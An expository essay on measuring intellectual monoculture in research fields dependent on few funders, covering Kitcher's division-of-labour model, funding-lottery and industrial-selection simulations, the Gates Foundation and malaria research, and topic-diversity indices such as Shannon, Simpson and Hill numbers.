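# Measuring intellectual monoculture in research fields that depend on few funders

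## What an intellectual monoculture is

A research field is an intellectual monoculture when most of its effort goes to a few similar questions, methods or assumptions. The term comes from farming, where a single crop planted over a large area is easy to manage but also easy for one disease to wipe out. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, use "scientific monoculture" for a research domain in which one approach spreads at the expense of others, and they expect this to make science less innovative and more vulnerable to error. They also warn that scientists may not notice because of what they call the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that suit their tools. Messeri and Crockett were writing about AI tools, but a shared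 source of funding could plausibly produce the same blind spot, since researchers seldom hear about projects that nobody funded.

People tend to worry about intellectual monoculture in fields with few funders. Critics have raised this concern about medical research funded by drug companies and science funded by the military. More recently, they have raised it about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as intended), where philanthropic donors have supplied a good part of the grants.

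### Money, topics and conclusions

People who complain of intellectual monoculture often confuse three conditions: a field's money comes from few sources, its researchers work on few topics, and its researchers agree about the answers. Any one can hold without the other two.

A field with a single funder can still explore widely. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated a scientific community that depends on one central funding body. The funder's rule for choosing projects changed how widely the community explored, and when there was a lot to explore, rules that included a lottery did significantly better than peer review, in which fellow experts judge the proposals. The simulation shows only that a field can have both a single funder and wide exploration. But a funder that chooses projects by lottery doesn't need the winners to work on similar things or to agree.

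Research topics can cluster without a dominant funder. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers that used AI methods with those that didn't, among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI-using papers, and the contraction appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. The use of AI in a topic was almost unrelated to funders' priorities, but the availability of data mattered a good deal. Scientists with many different funders had clustered on the same data-rich problems, though the effect is small, and a gap between two groups of papers is weaker evidence than watching one field narrow over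 time.

Chemistry offers an old example of agreement without monoculture. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) recounts in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that the phlogiston theory of burning was dead by 1804, though almost every chemist in Europe had favoured it thirty years earlier. Those chemists lived in several countries under different patrons, and agreeing about combustion did not stop them from studying other subjects. Within a few years, John Dalton was working on atomic weights and Humphry Davy was splitting compounds with electricity.

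An intellectual monoculture is a narrow range of topics, methods or assumptions in a research field. Concentrated funding may cause this narrowness, which may in turn lead researchers to agree, but neither the funding nor the agreement is itself a monoculture.

Science-policy writers also use "funding concentration" to mean giving large grants to a few research groups instead of small grants to many. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on that practice. Of the 19 studies that related grant size to performance, 17 found that larger grants had no benefit, a negative effect, or returns that levelled off above some threshold. Most of those studies counted publications and citations, though, which reveal little about the range of ideas in a field. The practice is also separate from the number of funders, since one foundation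 may support hundreds of small groups and a dozen may all back the same laboratory. "Funder concentration" means the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources.

### Settled questions and abandoned ones

A field also narrows when it learns something. Chemists gave up phlogiston when the evidence contradicted it, and they put their effort to better use. Researchers also abandon a method when another plainly outperforms it. In both cases, the field loses variety that has already served its purpose.

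It is different when an alternative loses its supporters before anyone has tested it properly. Researchers then cannot know what they gave up, and if the surviving approach is wrong, few people are in a position to find out. Medicine's standard example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that is the major cause of the disease, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. Doctors had considered a bacterial explanation since the nineteenth century, but then dropped it for decades and treated ulcers mainly as a problem of stomach acid. This is usually blamed on a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, using a method unsuited to detecting spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*.

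In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked that account against the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They describe more gradual causes. Early bacteriologists had suspected the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Meanwhile, surgeons were getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. One small study found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but hardly anyone followed it up.

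None of these causes involves a funder. To a specialist in 1950, the acid approach would have looked like the winner because its treatments worked. People inside a field can find it hard to tell whether it has narrowed too early or for good reason. The difference depends on whether anyone had fairly tested the losing idea.

Variety is not good in itself. People who pursue a poor approach use up time and money, and in medicine they may also harm patients. A field of thirty people with thirty separate questions may never put enough effort into any one of them to answer it. Outsiders can also exploit a disagreement that goes on too long. For example, tobacco companies once paid for research on asbestos, a real hazard, to prolong doubt about whether smoke was a main cause of lung disease.

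### Kitcher's argument for dividing the work

When the evidence for two theories is finely balanced, a field should have people working on both. Kitcher imagines that in April 1787 the evidence gives phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, until an experiment swaps the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides almost at once. Each chemist has behaved rationally, but the community has had no one working on the other theory, either before or after the experiment.

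Kitcher grants that a chemist can believe the likelier theory while working on the other one, but he thinks this leaves the puzzle unsolved. A chemist who cares only about reaching the truth herself has no reason to develop an idea she thinks is probably false. She gains a reason once she takes into account what her colleagues are doing. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no available force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for having du Toit, even if he judged the evidence badly.

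The mathematics concerns *N* chemists who want the structure of a molecule and have two methods for finding it. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly it responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that both methods cannot succeed, so the community's overall chance is simply the sum of the two, and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Call the more promising method 1 and the less promising one 2. The sum is highest when an additional worker would add equally much to either, which happens at

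*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

workers on method 1. Some chemists should therefore use method 2 whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*: when the workforce is large, say, or the gap in promise is modest.

Suppose *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3, *k* is 0.2 and there are twenty chemists. If all twenty use method 1, the chance of success is 58.9%. If twelve use method 1 and eight use method 2, it rises to 78.5%. But with only three chemists, the chance is highest if all three use method 1.

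Kitcher also considers a case in which a method yields little until a critical mass of people work on it. A community large enough to develop both methods fully should divide, but if developing even one would take the entire workforce or more, everyone should join the better one. This formalizes the worry about scatter, which is most serious in small fields.

Kitcher also argues that vanity may help. Chemists who each want a prize for the discovery will avoid a crowded method, because they would share its odds with too many rivals. With the illustrative numbers above, twenty prize-seekers split fifteen and five between the methods. This gives their community a 76.0% chance of success, which is higher than that of the high-minded community that put everyone on method 1. Vanity can fail to help when a method needs a critical mass, because a chemist who switches to it alone achieves nothing.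 Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head could break this deadlock by moving a whole group at once. A large funder could also break it, but could just as easily create it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, similarly argues that how a community divides its effort depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on an invisible hand.

The case for dividing labour is less general than this may suggest. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors behind the conclusion that a mix of search strategies is better, which Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon had drawn from a well-known later model. They also argued that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. Kitcher's result depends on his numbers, as the case of three chemists shows.

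### Agendas in AI alignment

Work in alignment is divided among research agendas, each defined by its question, its method and its assumption about why the answer would help. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. They run experiments on the network's internal parts, and they assume that a dangerous goal would leave traces there that a person could find. Researchers in scalable oversight ask how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In a typical experiment, one AI system criticises another's answer in front of a human judge, and the researchers hope that good enough feedback will produce good behaviour. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics. Its researchers try to define what it means for an agent to have a goal or to accept correction, because they expect methods that lack such a theory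 to fail on systems much more capable than people.

The assumptions matter for judging variety because these agendas can fail separately. If a network's goals cannot be read from its internals, interpretability would be much less useful for safety, but oversight might still work. A hundred papers that share one assumption could all fail together if it is false. However, Kitcher's formula cannot be used to work out how many people should pursue each agenda, because nobody knows the probabilities and researchers have no agreed way of recognising a correct answer.

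### Grants and the case against funders

A research grant pays for a proposed piece of work. The funder judges the researcher's proposal, often with the help of outside experts, and the winner receives a fixed sum for a fixed term and must apply again when it ends. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, contrast such project grants with block funding, the recurring money that supports a research organisation as a whole. They write that researchers in fields that depend on project grants compete both for recognition and for the chance to continue their research at all.

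Companies and government laboratories have direct control over their in-house research. They employ the scientists, and their managers can assign projects, stop them, or keep the results private. A grant-maker's influence is less direct. It can support some researchers over others (a selection effect), and researchers can change their plans to suit what it funds (a steering effect).

Showing that funders have caused a monoculture requires evidence of four things. First, the field's money must come from few sources. Second, its researchers must depend on those sources, meaning that one funder supplies a large share of their budgets and they could not replace it if it left. Third, their work must have become narrower, as measured by, for example, an index of topic diversity. Fourth, the dependence must have caused the narrowing, so that the field would have stayed broader with more funders.

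A dispute over malaria research shows how easily people assert the whole chain from concentrated funding to uniform views on evidence for part of it. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, complained in a memorandum that the Gates Foundation's dominance risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008) reported that the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, whereas in the late 1990s the field had received as little as $84 million a year from all sources. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" in which each had an interest in protecting the others' work. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review.

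The spending figures show that malaria research had one very large funder, and the memorandum is a well-placed official's testimony about dependence on it. Neither measures the range of malaria research before and after the money came. Drug makers had largely abandoned the field by the late 1990s, so some projects might have had no funding without Gates money, and malaria research could have broadened even as one funder came to dominate it. Evidence on whether funders change what researchers study is scarce in other fields too. Gläser and Laudel's review of the literature on funding agencies found many studies of how agencies choose proposals but very few that traced how those choices changed what researchers studied.

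## How a dominant funder can narrow a field

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half using approach A and half approach B. A funder supports 40 of the A researchers and 10 of the B researchers, and everyone without a grant leaves. Approach A's share of the field rises to 80% through a selection effect, although nobody has changed views. If instead all 100 stay, but 30 of the B researchers switch to A because they expect it to be easier to fund, A's share also rises to 80%, this time through a steering effect.

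Selection and steering would produce much the same count of papers by topic. Telling them apart requires following individual researchers over time, because selection changes who is in the field, while steering changes what the same people work on. The difference also matters to a funder that wants to avoid narrowing a field, because promising grantees complete freedom may prevent steering but doesn't undo selection if the funder has already picked people who would choose the work it prefers.

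### Choosing whom to support

A funder can bias a field without pressuring anyone. Holman and Bruner (2017) describe an example from heart medicine in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Around 1980, many doctors believed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, and his group tested whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. A survival study took years and cost far more.

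Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the methods he had used before companies funded him, and his funding continued. Researchers like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator. By 1986 even some cardiologists without company money were judging the drugs by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

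If a funder selects researchers in this way, the records of those it supports should already differ from other researchers' records before the first grant, and their methods should stay the same afterwards. Researchers who drift away from the favoured method, as Winkle did, will tend to lose their funding. Checking this properly requires a list of the people the funder turned down or never approached. Without one, an observer can't tell whether the funder picked similar people or everyone in the field was already similar.

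### Topic calls and guesswork

The most open form of steering is a call for proposals on a topic the funder has chosen. A funder can achieve much the same by announcing a goal. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the worldwide eradication of malaria, and their foundation then heavily emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. According to *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, a news summary by the American health-policy organisation KFF, people who received this vaccine could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them would not infect anyone else. Such a vaccine makes most sense if the aim is to eradicate the disease rather than to protect the recipient.

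If a call for proposals steers researchers, work on its topic should rise soon after the announcement, partly because people who worked on other topics switch to it. The rise should be smaller among similar researchers who don't depend on the funder. Timing alone may mislead, because funders often choose topics that scientists are already moving towards. Comparing calls that name a topic with calls that leave it open helps with this problem, and the military has run both kinds.

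Applicants can also shape their proposals around what they guess a funder wants. Avin describes a researcher writing a proposal as balancing what she finds interesting, or good for her career, against "what might get funded". Avin also cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues measured the novelty of research proposals by the share of their key terms that were missing from the existing literature. Reviewers gave the highest scores when about half the terms were new, and scores dropped steeply above 70%. Applicants who notice this pattern have a reason to make an unusual idea look more ordinary or to save it for later.

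If researchers guess at what a funder wants, their proposals should show it, including the unsuccessful ones. Applications would become more like the funder's past awards even when it had issued no call, and a researcher would pitch different projects to different funders. She might choose yet another project if the money came without conditions. But most funders keep rejected proposals private, and an idea that its author never wrote down leaves no record. Investigators can ask about such ideas in interviews and surveys, but people may not remember or admit why they dropped a project. Holman, in *What, Me Worry?* (2021), reviews surveys in which Italian and Spanish academics gave research money as their main reason for working with companies, while worrying that the work might limit their academic freedom. These answers show that funding attracts researchers, but not how much it changed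 their choice of topic.

### Reviewers in common

A proposal can have fewer independent chances of being funded than there are funders. If five foundations consult the same few experts, all five will probably reject an idea that those experts dislike.

The names of advisers and reviewers should show whether any experts advise several funders or review for a funder that also supports them. If funders share experts, their decisions would agree more often than the quality of the proposals can explain. Agreement alone proves little, because independent reviewers should also agree about very good or very bad proposals. A better test would send the same proposals to panels that share members and to panels that don't, then compare the decisions.

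Avin's simulation shows how much may depend on what reviewers know. Each square on a large grid represents a possible research project, and neighbouring squares represent similar projects. The height of a square represents the value of the project's result. One central body funds everyone. A researcher works on a project for two to seven years, reports the result, and then applies for funding to move to the most valuable neighbouring square. She competes with newcomers whose projects lie at random places on the grid, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Each run covers fifty years, and the community's score is the total value of the projects it completes.

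Avin compared several rules for choosing which proposals to fund. Under an ideal rule that no real funder could follow, the funder knows the true value of every proposal and picks the best. Under the rule that represents peer review, reviewers can judge only projects within two squares of something that someone has already worked on, so they fund the best of those and reject the rest. A third rule is a lottery, and a fourth keeps funding the original researchers forever and admits no newcomers. Under a fifth, which Avin calls triage, reviewers award half the grants and a lottery distributes the other half among projects too unfamiliar for them to judge.

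The value of projects changes as the researchers work. Repeating a finished project has no value, and a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects while opening a promising new area elsewhere on the grid. When project values changed in these ways, the lottery and triage did about as well on large grids as the ideal rule. Peer review did worse, even though Avin's reviewers never misjudge a project familiar enough for them to assess, because they keep funding areas where earlier discoveries have already used up much of the value.

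Avin found the lottery's advantage on grids of at least 100 by 100 squares. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, choosing by past success did slightly better than a lottery on small grids. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects two or three squares away, but its lead became doubtful when they could see further. Triage stayed ahead of peer review even at four or five squares. Avin's researchers are all equally able, so his lottery never passes over a better scientist for a worse one. They also don't share findings until a grant ends, whereas real scientists talk to each other during their work.

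Avin did not vary the number of funders. In his model, the harm comes from what reviewers cannot judge, so ten agencies that relied on the same reviewers would have the same blind spot as one. A single agency could reduce the harm by awarding some of its money by lottery.

### Who trains the next generation

A grant can also influence a field long after the money has run out, because well-funded researchers train more students. Suppose that equal numbers of researchers use approaches A and B, and that each A researcher trains twice as many successors as each B researcher. The ratio of A to B then doubles every generation, so A's share of the field rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three generations. This happens without anyone switching approaches, and every student may sincerely believe in the one she learned.

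If A trains *r* successors for each one that B trains, its share after *t* generations is

*rᵗ* / (*rᵗ* + 1)

A small advantage therefore narrows a field slowly. If *r* is 1.1, A has only 57% of the field after three generations and takes 22 generations to reach 89%.

It also matters whether the field is growing. Suppose 50 people work on A and 50 on B, and every A researcher trains two successors while every B researcher trains one. After three generations, A's share is 89% whether or not the field has grown. If there are posts for everyone trained, 400 people work on A and 50 still work on B. But if the field has only 100 posts, B falls to about 11 people, which may be too few to keep it going.

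Holman and Bruner simulated this process to see whether it could mislead a field of honest researchers. In the simulation, twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better because patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of the option she currently thinks is better. She then updates her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

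Their methods differ, so the success rates they record are scattered around the true ones. A researcher who counts suppressed heartbeats as a success, for example, will rate the drug more highly than one who counts survivors. From time to time someone leaves, and a newcomer arrives and learns the method of one of the others. The chance that she learns it from researcher *k* is

*E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ

where *E*ₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs in a round and the sum covers everyone who might train her. Productive researchers therefore pass on their methods more often.

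A company then offers grants. In the main simulations, it funds anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is, which means a recorded success rate above 48%. The grant pays for extra trials, which give the recipient more influence on her colleagues' beliefs and a better chance of training a newcomer. It does not affect her own judgement. An average researcher runs 75 trials a round, so a grant for another 75 would make her twice as likely as an average unfunded colleague to pass on her method, the same advantage as in the simpler example.

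Even small grants made the community significantly less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and larger grants reduced the likelihood further. The company had no such influence when all the researchers used the same method, because it then had nobody to favour. Even without company money, the community did worse as methods became more varied, because some methods made the drug look better than no treatment.

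Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that supported any researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round. This made things worse if the agency counted company-funded trials. Half the researchers would pass that threshold unaided, but nine in ten would with a company grant worth 20 trials. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials. A second funder may therefore strengthen the first one's influence if it rewards the output that the first one paid for.

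Holman's review covers many studies in which academics who worked with companies published more papers, at least up to a point. Policy researchers count this as a benefit, but in the simulation the company's preferred method spreads through this extra output.

The mechanism does not depend on the company's motives, so a charity that sincerely preferred one method could set off the same process. It does depend heavily on the assumption that newcomers copy productive people and that nobody investigates why two methods disagree. Real cardiologists did investigate, and the trial that exposed the danger of the heart drugs counted deaths. Several researchers with industry funding helped to lead it.

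If training has narrowed a field, the change should appear mainly among newcomers, several years after the money arrived. Dissertations usually name a supervisor, so an investigator can check whether students use their supervisors' methods and whether most of those students trained in the best-funded laboratories. If senior researchers changed their methods at the same time as the newcomers, steering or new evidence is a more likely cause.

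### Dropping an idea too soon

Kitcher's argument for dividing a field's effort leaves open how long people should persist with the less promising idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman addressed that question in 2010 with a model that Holman and Bruner later adapted. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how the model works and tests how far its results hold.

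In Zollman's version, everyone uses the same reliable method and there is no funder. The researchers have two treatments whose success rates differ by only one in a thousand. Each researcher starts with a random opinion of the treatments, uses the one she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of her network neighbours. Zollman compared networks in which everyone hears from everyone with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each researcher hears from two others. The well-connected groups agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse treatment.

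If the better treatment happens to do badly in a few early trials, everyone in a fully connected group hears about it and may abandon the treatment. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, the bad results reach only a few people at first, so the others keep testing the treatment.

Zollman found that stubbornness could protect a group in the same way. If researchers began with strong opinions, they kept testing both treatments even when everyone shared results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman called the aim "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. His historical example was the peptic ulcer, but it is a poor example of results spreading too quickly, given Radomski and colleagues' correction of the story about Palmer's study.

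Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with groups of 4 to 100 people, larger differences between the treatments and many batch sizes. Sparse networks helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, hearing from fewer people just slowed everyone down. The broader idea that temporary diversity helps groups solve problems has wider support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the things that help groups, from habit to imperfect communication, work by preserving different solutions while the group decides.

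A dominant funder could recreate the problem in Zollman's fully connected group. If it reads one discouraging result and stops funding every team that works on an idea, the teams all stop at once, whatever they believe about the idea. Several funders with separate advisers would be less likely to withdraw at the same time, which is one reason to want more than one large funder in a small field such as AI alignment. This problem would show up as a group of projects ending within one round of grants after a discouraging result, even though the evidence was too thin to settle the question.

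### Malaria and the Gates Foundation

People have alleged several of these effects in malaria research. The spending McNeil reported works out to about $150 million a year from the Gates Foundation alone, nearly twice what the whole field received in a lean year of the late 1990s.

Kochi's complaint about a "cartel" was mainly about reviewers. He wrote that the ties between grantees made independent reviews of proposals harder to get, and he described the foundation's decisions as "a closed internal process". His main example was intermittent preventive treatment for infants, in which babies receive an older malaria drug at their vaccination visits. Early studies had found that the treatment reduced malaria cases by about 25%, but each dose protected a baby for only a month, resistance to the drug was growing, and the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions. Kochi wrote that when World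 Health Organization (WHO) staff hesitated to recommend the treatment, the foundation and the scientists it supported responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

Yamada rejected the cartel charge. He said he did not know the details of the dispute over infants, but that researchers often disagreed about what their findings meant for policy. A WHO spokeswoman called the memorandum the view of one department and said the committees that set WHO policy included people who received no Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and described "group think" in policy groups that the foundation financed. But he blamed the forceful style of the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, rather than fear of the foundation. Yamada called that description inaccurate.

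Kochi was well placed to notice a problem, but he also had a stake in the matter, because the foundation was funding work that overlapped with the WHO's own, including a $105 million institute to judge which treatments work and to rank countries' health systems. The dispute over infants was about what to recommend rather than what to study, so it is better evidence of pressure to agree than of a narrow range of research.

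Other reports make the worry about shared reviewers more plausible. The Scientist's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* reports that, in the foundation's early years, three experts made the key recommendations on some $550 million a year in global health grants. One grant gave a London school $40 million for malaria work, about twenty times what its scientists would normally have called a large grant. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) adds that Rabinovich sat on an important board within the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), another major funder of malaria research, and that the WHO was the foundation's fourth-largest grantee. People in nominally separate organisations therefore had ties to each other, but these reports don't show that the same experts rejected the same proposals.

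*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion, awarded from 1998 to 2007 for all kinds of health work, and found that twenty organisations received 65% of the money. Recipients of major Gates malaria awards replied in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that this was seriously misleading, because many organisations pass money on to others. The money given to those twenty could therefore have reached hundreds of research teams, or only a few with similar plans.

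More recent spending figures show that malaria research has several large funders. According to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025), an annual survey of spending on neglected diseases, malaria research and development received $690 million in 2023, with 29% from the NIH and 26% from the Gates Foundation. The Star's *Top funders for malaria related research and development globally* (2025) puts the foundation's 2024 share at 24%, just behind the combined 25% from industry. But the number of funders giving at least $10 million fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023, partly because public agencies in the United States and Britain cut their spending. A field can therefore come to depend more on a foundation even if the foundation has not grown. The field may also depend on the Gates Foundation for information, since the foundation has paid for the survey from the start, according to Policy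 Cures Research's *G-FINDER* page.

The foundation can change how much money goes to particular types of product. Its spending on malaria vaccines nearly tripled in 2023, with most of the increase going to its own medical research institute. Spending on biologics, a class of medicines that includes antibodies, rose suddenly in 2022 and fell by almost half in 2023, and the foundation was responsible for both changes. Spending on most other malaria products stayed fairly stable.

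Impact Global Health found a larger shift in research on dengue, another disease spread by mosquitoes. The NIH had been the biggest dengue funder every year until 2022, but by 2023 its spending was 69% below its 2016 peak, and companies were spending more than three times as much. Over the same years, spending on basic research fell by two-thirds, while drug development reached a record $81 million of the $113 million total. The NIH mostly pays for basic research and companies mostly pay for products, so the type of work changed with the type of funder. We can't tell from spending totals whether dengue researchers changed topics or different researchers got the money.

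The 2007 call to eradicate malaria is the best evidence of steering, because the public goal came first and particular vaccines and drugs then gained attention. Six years later, the foundation announced a plan to "synchronize the efforts of the malaria community worldwide", as KFF's *Gates Foundation Recommits To Coordinating Malaria Eradication Efforts* reported. Synchronising efforts may avoid waste, but it could also lead everyone to drop the same idea at once. None of these later reports measures the range of malaria research either, or compares people who had Gates money with people who didn't.

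### When a large funder widens a field

The case for the Gates Foundation starts with the neglect of malaria before the foundation began funding work on it. The foundation's *Strategy Overview Malaria* (2011) describes its aim as working on problems that "get too little attention and funding". The Lancet's *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009), an editorial that also expresses reservations, credits the foundation with starting a new era of scientific commitment to global health. If five small funders support ten projects and a sixth has enough money for thirty more, the sixth will dominate the field. But if even a few of its projects address new questions, the field will study a wider range of questions than before.

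A large funder is also well placed to divide the work among approaches deliberately. If ten small funders can each afford one project, and all consider approach A slightly more promising than B, each may sensibly choose A, leaving nobody on B. A single funder with ten grants can give three to B. It could also adopt something like Avin's triage and reserve money for proposals that reviewers find too strange to judge.

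Private foundations have some freedom to support unpopular ideas because they don't have to justify each grant to taxpayers. Avin suggests that public agencies may prefer steady, predictable results because politicians ask them to account for their spending. Kochi complained that the Gates Foundation was "accountable to none other than itself", but the same independence would allow it to back an unpopular idea for years.

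The foundation's Grand Challenges programme, which spread grants across many health projects, illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of letting one organisation choose what to fund. In a summary of a New York Times report from December 2010, KFF lists reasons why the foundation did not renew some of the grants. Some projects were failing, for scientific or political reasons, and in other cases someone else had found a better approach. A funder that backs many different projects should expect to drop many of them for such reasons. But in some cases the foundation had changed the goal. A dominant funder that changes a goal can end several different projects at once, even if none of them has failed.

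A funder's records should show whether it is deliberately diversifying a field. If it is, its grants should cover a wider range of approaches than the rest of the field does, and some should go to people whom other funders had turned down. If the new approaches survive after the funder leaves, it has probably widened the field permanently.

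## Measuring the diversity of research topics

To find out whether a field has narrowed, researchers usually collect its papers or grants, sort them into topics, and calculate each topic's share of the total. They combine the shares into a single number, a diversity index, and compare it with a baseline such as the same field ten years earlier. Every step involves choices, some of which can make a field look narrower or broader when the research hasn't changed.

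### Collecting the work and sorting it

Most studies measure topic diversity using papers, because they are public and plentiful, but grants reflect a funder's choices more directly. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 8,715 education awards that the US National Science Foundation made from 1990 to 2020. An award describes what a researcher intends to do, before there are any papers to count. But the data include only successful proposals, so they can't show whether researchers proposed a wider range of topics than the foundation funded.

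The oldest way to assign topics is by hand or with a ready-made list, such as the subject categories in a citation database. A topic model is a statistical program that assigns topics automatically by finding groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, so "vaccine", "antibody" and "dose" might form one topic. It describes each document as a mixture, perhaps 60% one topic and 40% another. A language model can also turn each document into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, with similar documents close together. Researchers can then group neighbouring documents into topics, or skip topics and measure how far the documents spread.

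### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, divides diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly the work is spread over them, and disparity is how different they are from one another.

A measure that leaves out variety, balance or disparity can mislead. In one of Stirling's examples, a habitat with twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. In another, an energy supply that gets 90% of its energy from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources.

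Disparity also affects the other two properties, because someone has to decide which things are different enough to count separately. "Renewable energy" can be one category, or it can be split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and so on. Research agendas can also be grouped broadly or narrowly. A field with ten agendas lacks balance if 90% of its researchers work on one of them. If the ten are equally popular but differ only in detail, the field lacks disparity.

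### Shannon, Simpson and effective numbers

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of papers on topic *i*. The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares:

Σ*p*ᵢ²

Squaring each topic's share of a field's papers and adding the squares gives the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic, so a high value means a concentrated field. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and US regulators use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. It measures funder concentration when applied to funders' shares of a field's money.

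Shannon entropy is

*H* = −Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and it expresses how uncertain you would be about the topic of a paper picked at random. It is zero when every paper is on the same topic.

The raw values are hard to interpret. Suppose a field has eight equally popular topics and loses four, leaving the other four equally popular. Most people would say its diversity has halved, but its entropy falls only from 2.08 to 1.39, and the chance that two random papers are on different topics falls only from 87.5% to 75%.

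An effective number solves this problem. It is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same index value as the unequal ones observed. The formulas are

Shannon effective number = e^*H*

Simpson effective number = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²

and both fall from 8 to 4 in the example. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, calls the underlying requirement the replication principle: pooling two collections that have the same pattern of shares but no types in common should double the diversity.

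Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

(Σ*p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

Setting *q* to 0 in the formula for Hill numbers counts the topics, and setting it to 2 gives the Simpson version. The formula is undefined when *q* is 1, but the result approaches the Shannon version as *q* approaches 1. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that a higher *q* makes the measure less sensitive to rare types. Hill numbers have spread from ecology to the study of publications. For example, *Geant4 Silver Anniversary* (2023) applies them to the more than 60 research areas whose papers cite Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter.

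Suppose two fields have four topics each. In the first, every topic has 25% of the papers. The squared shares add up to 0.25 and the entropy is 1.386, so both effective numbers are 4. In the second, the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, which gives a Simpson effective number of 1.92. The entropy is 0.940, which gives a Shannon effective number of 2.56. By either measure, the second field is much less diverse, although it has the same number of topics.

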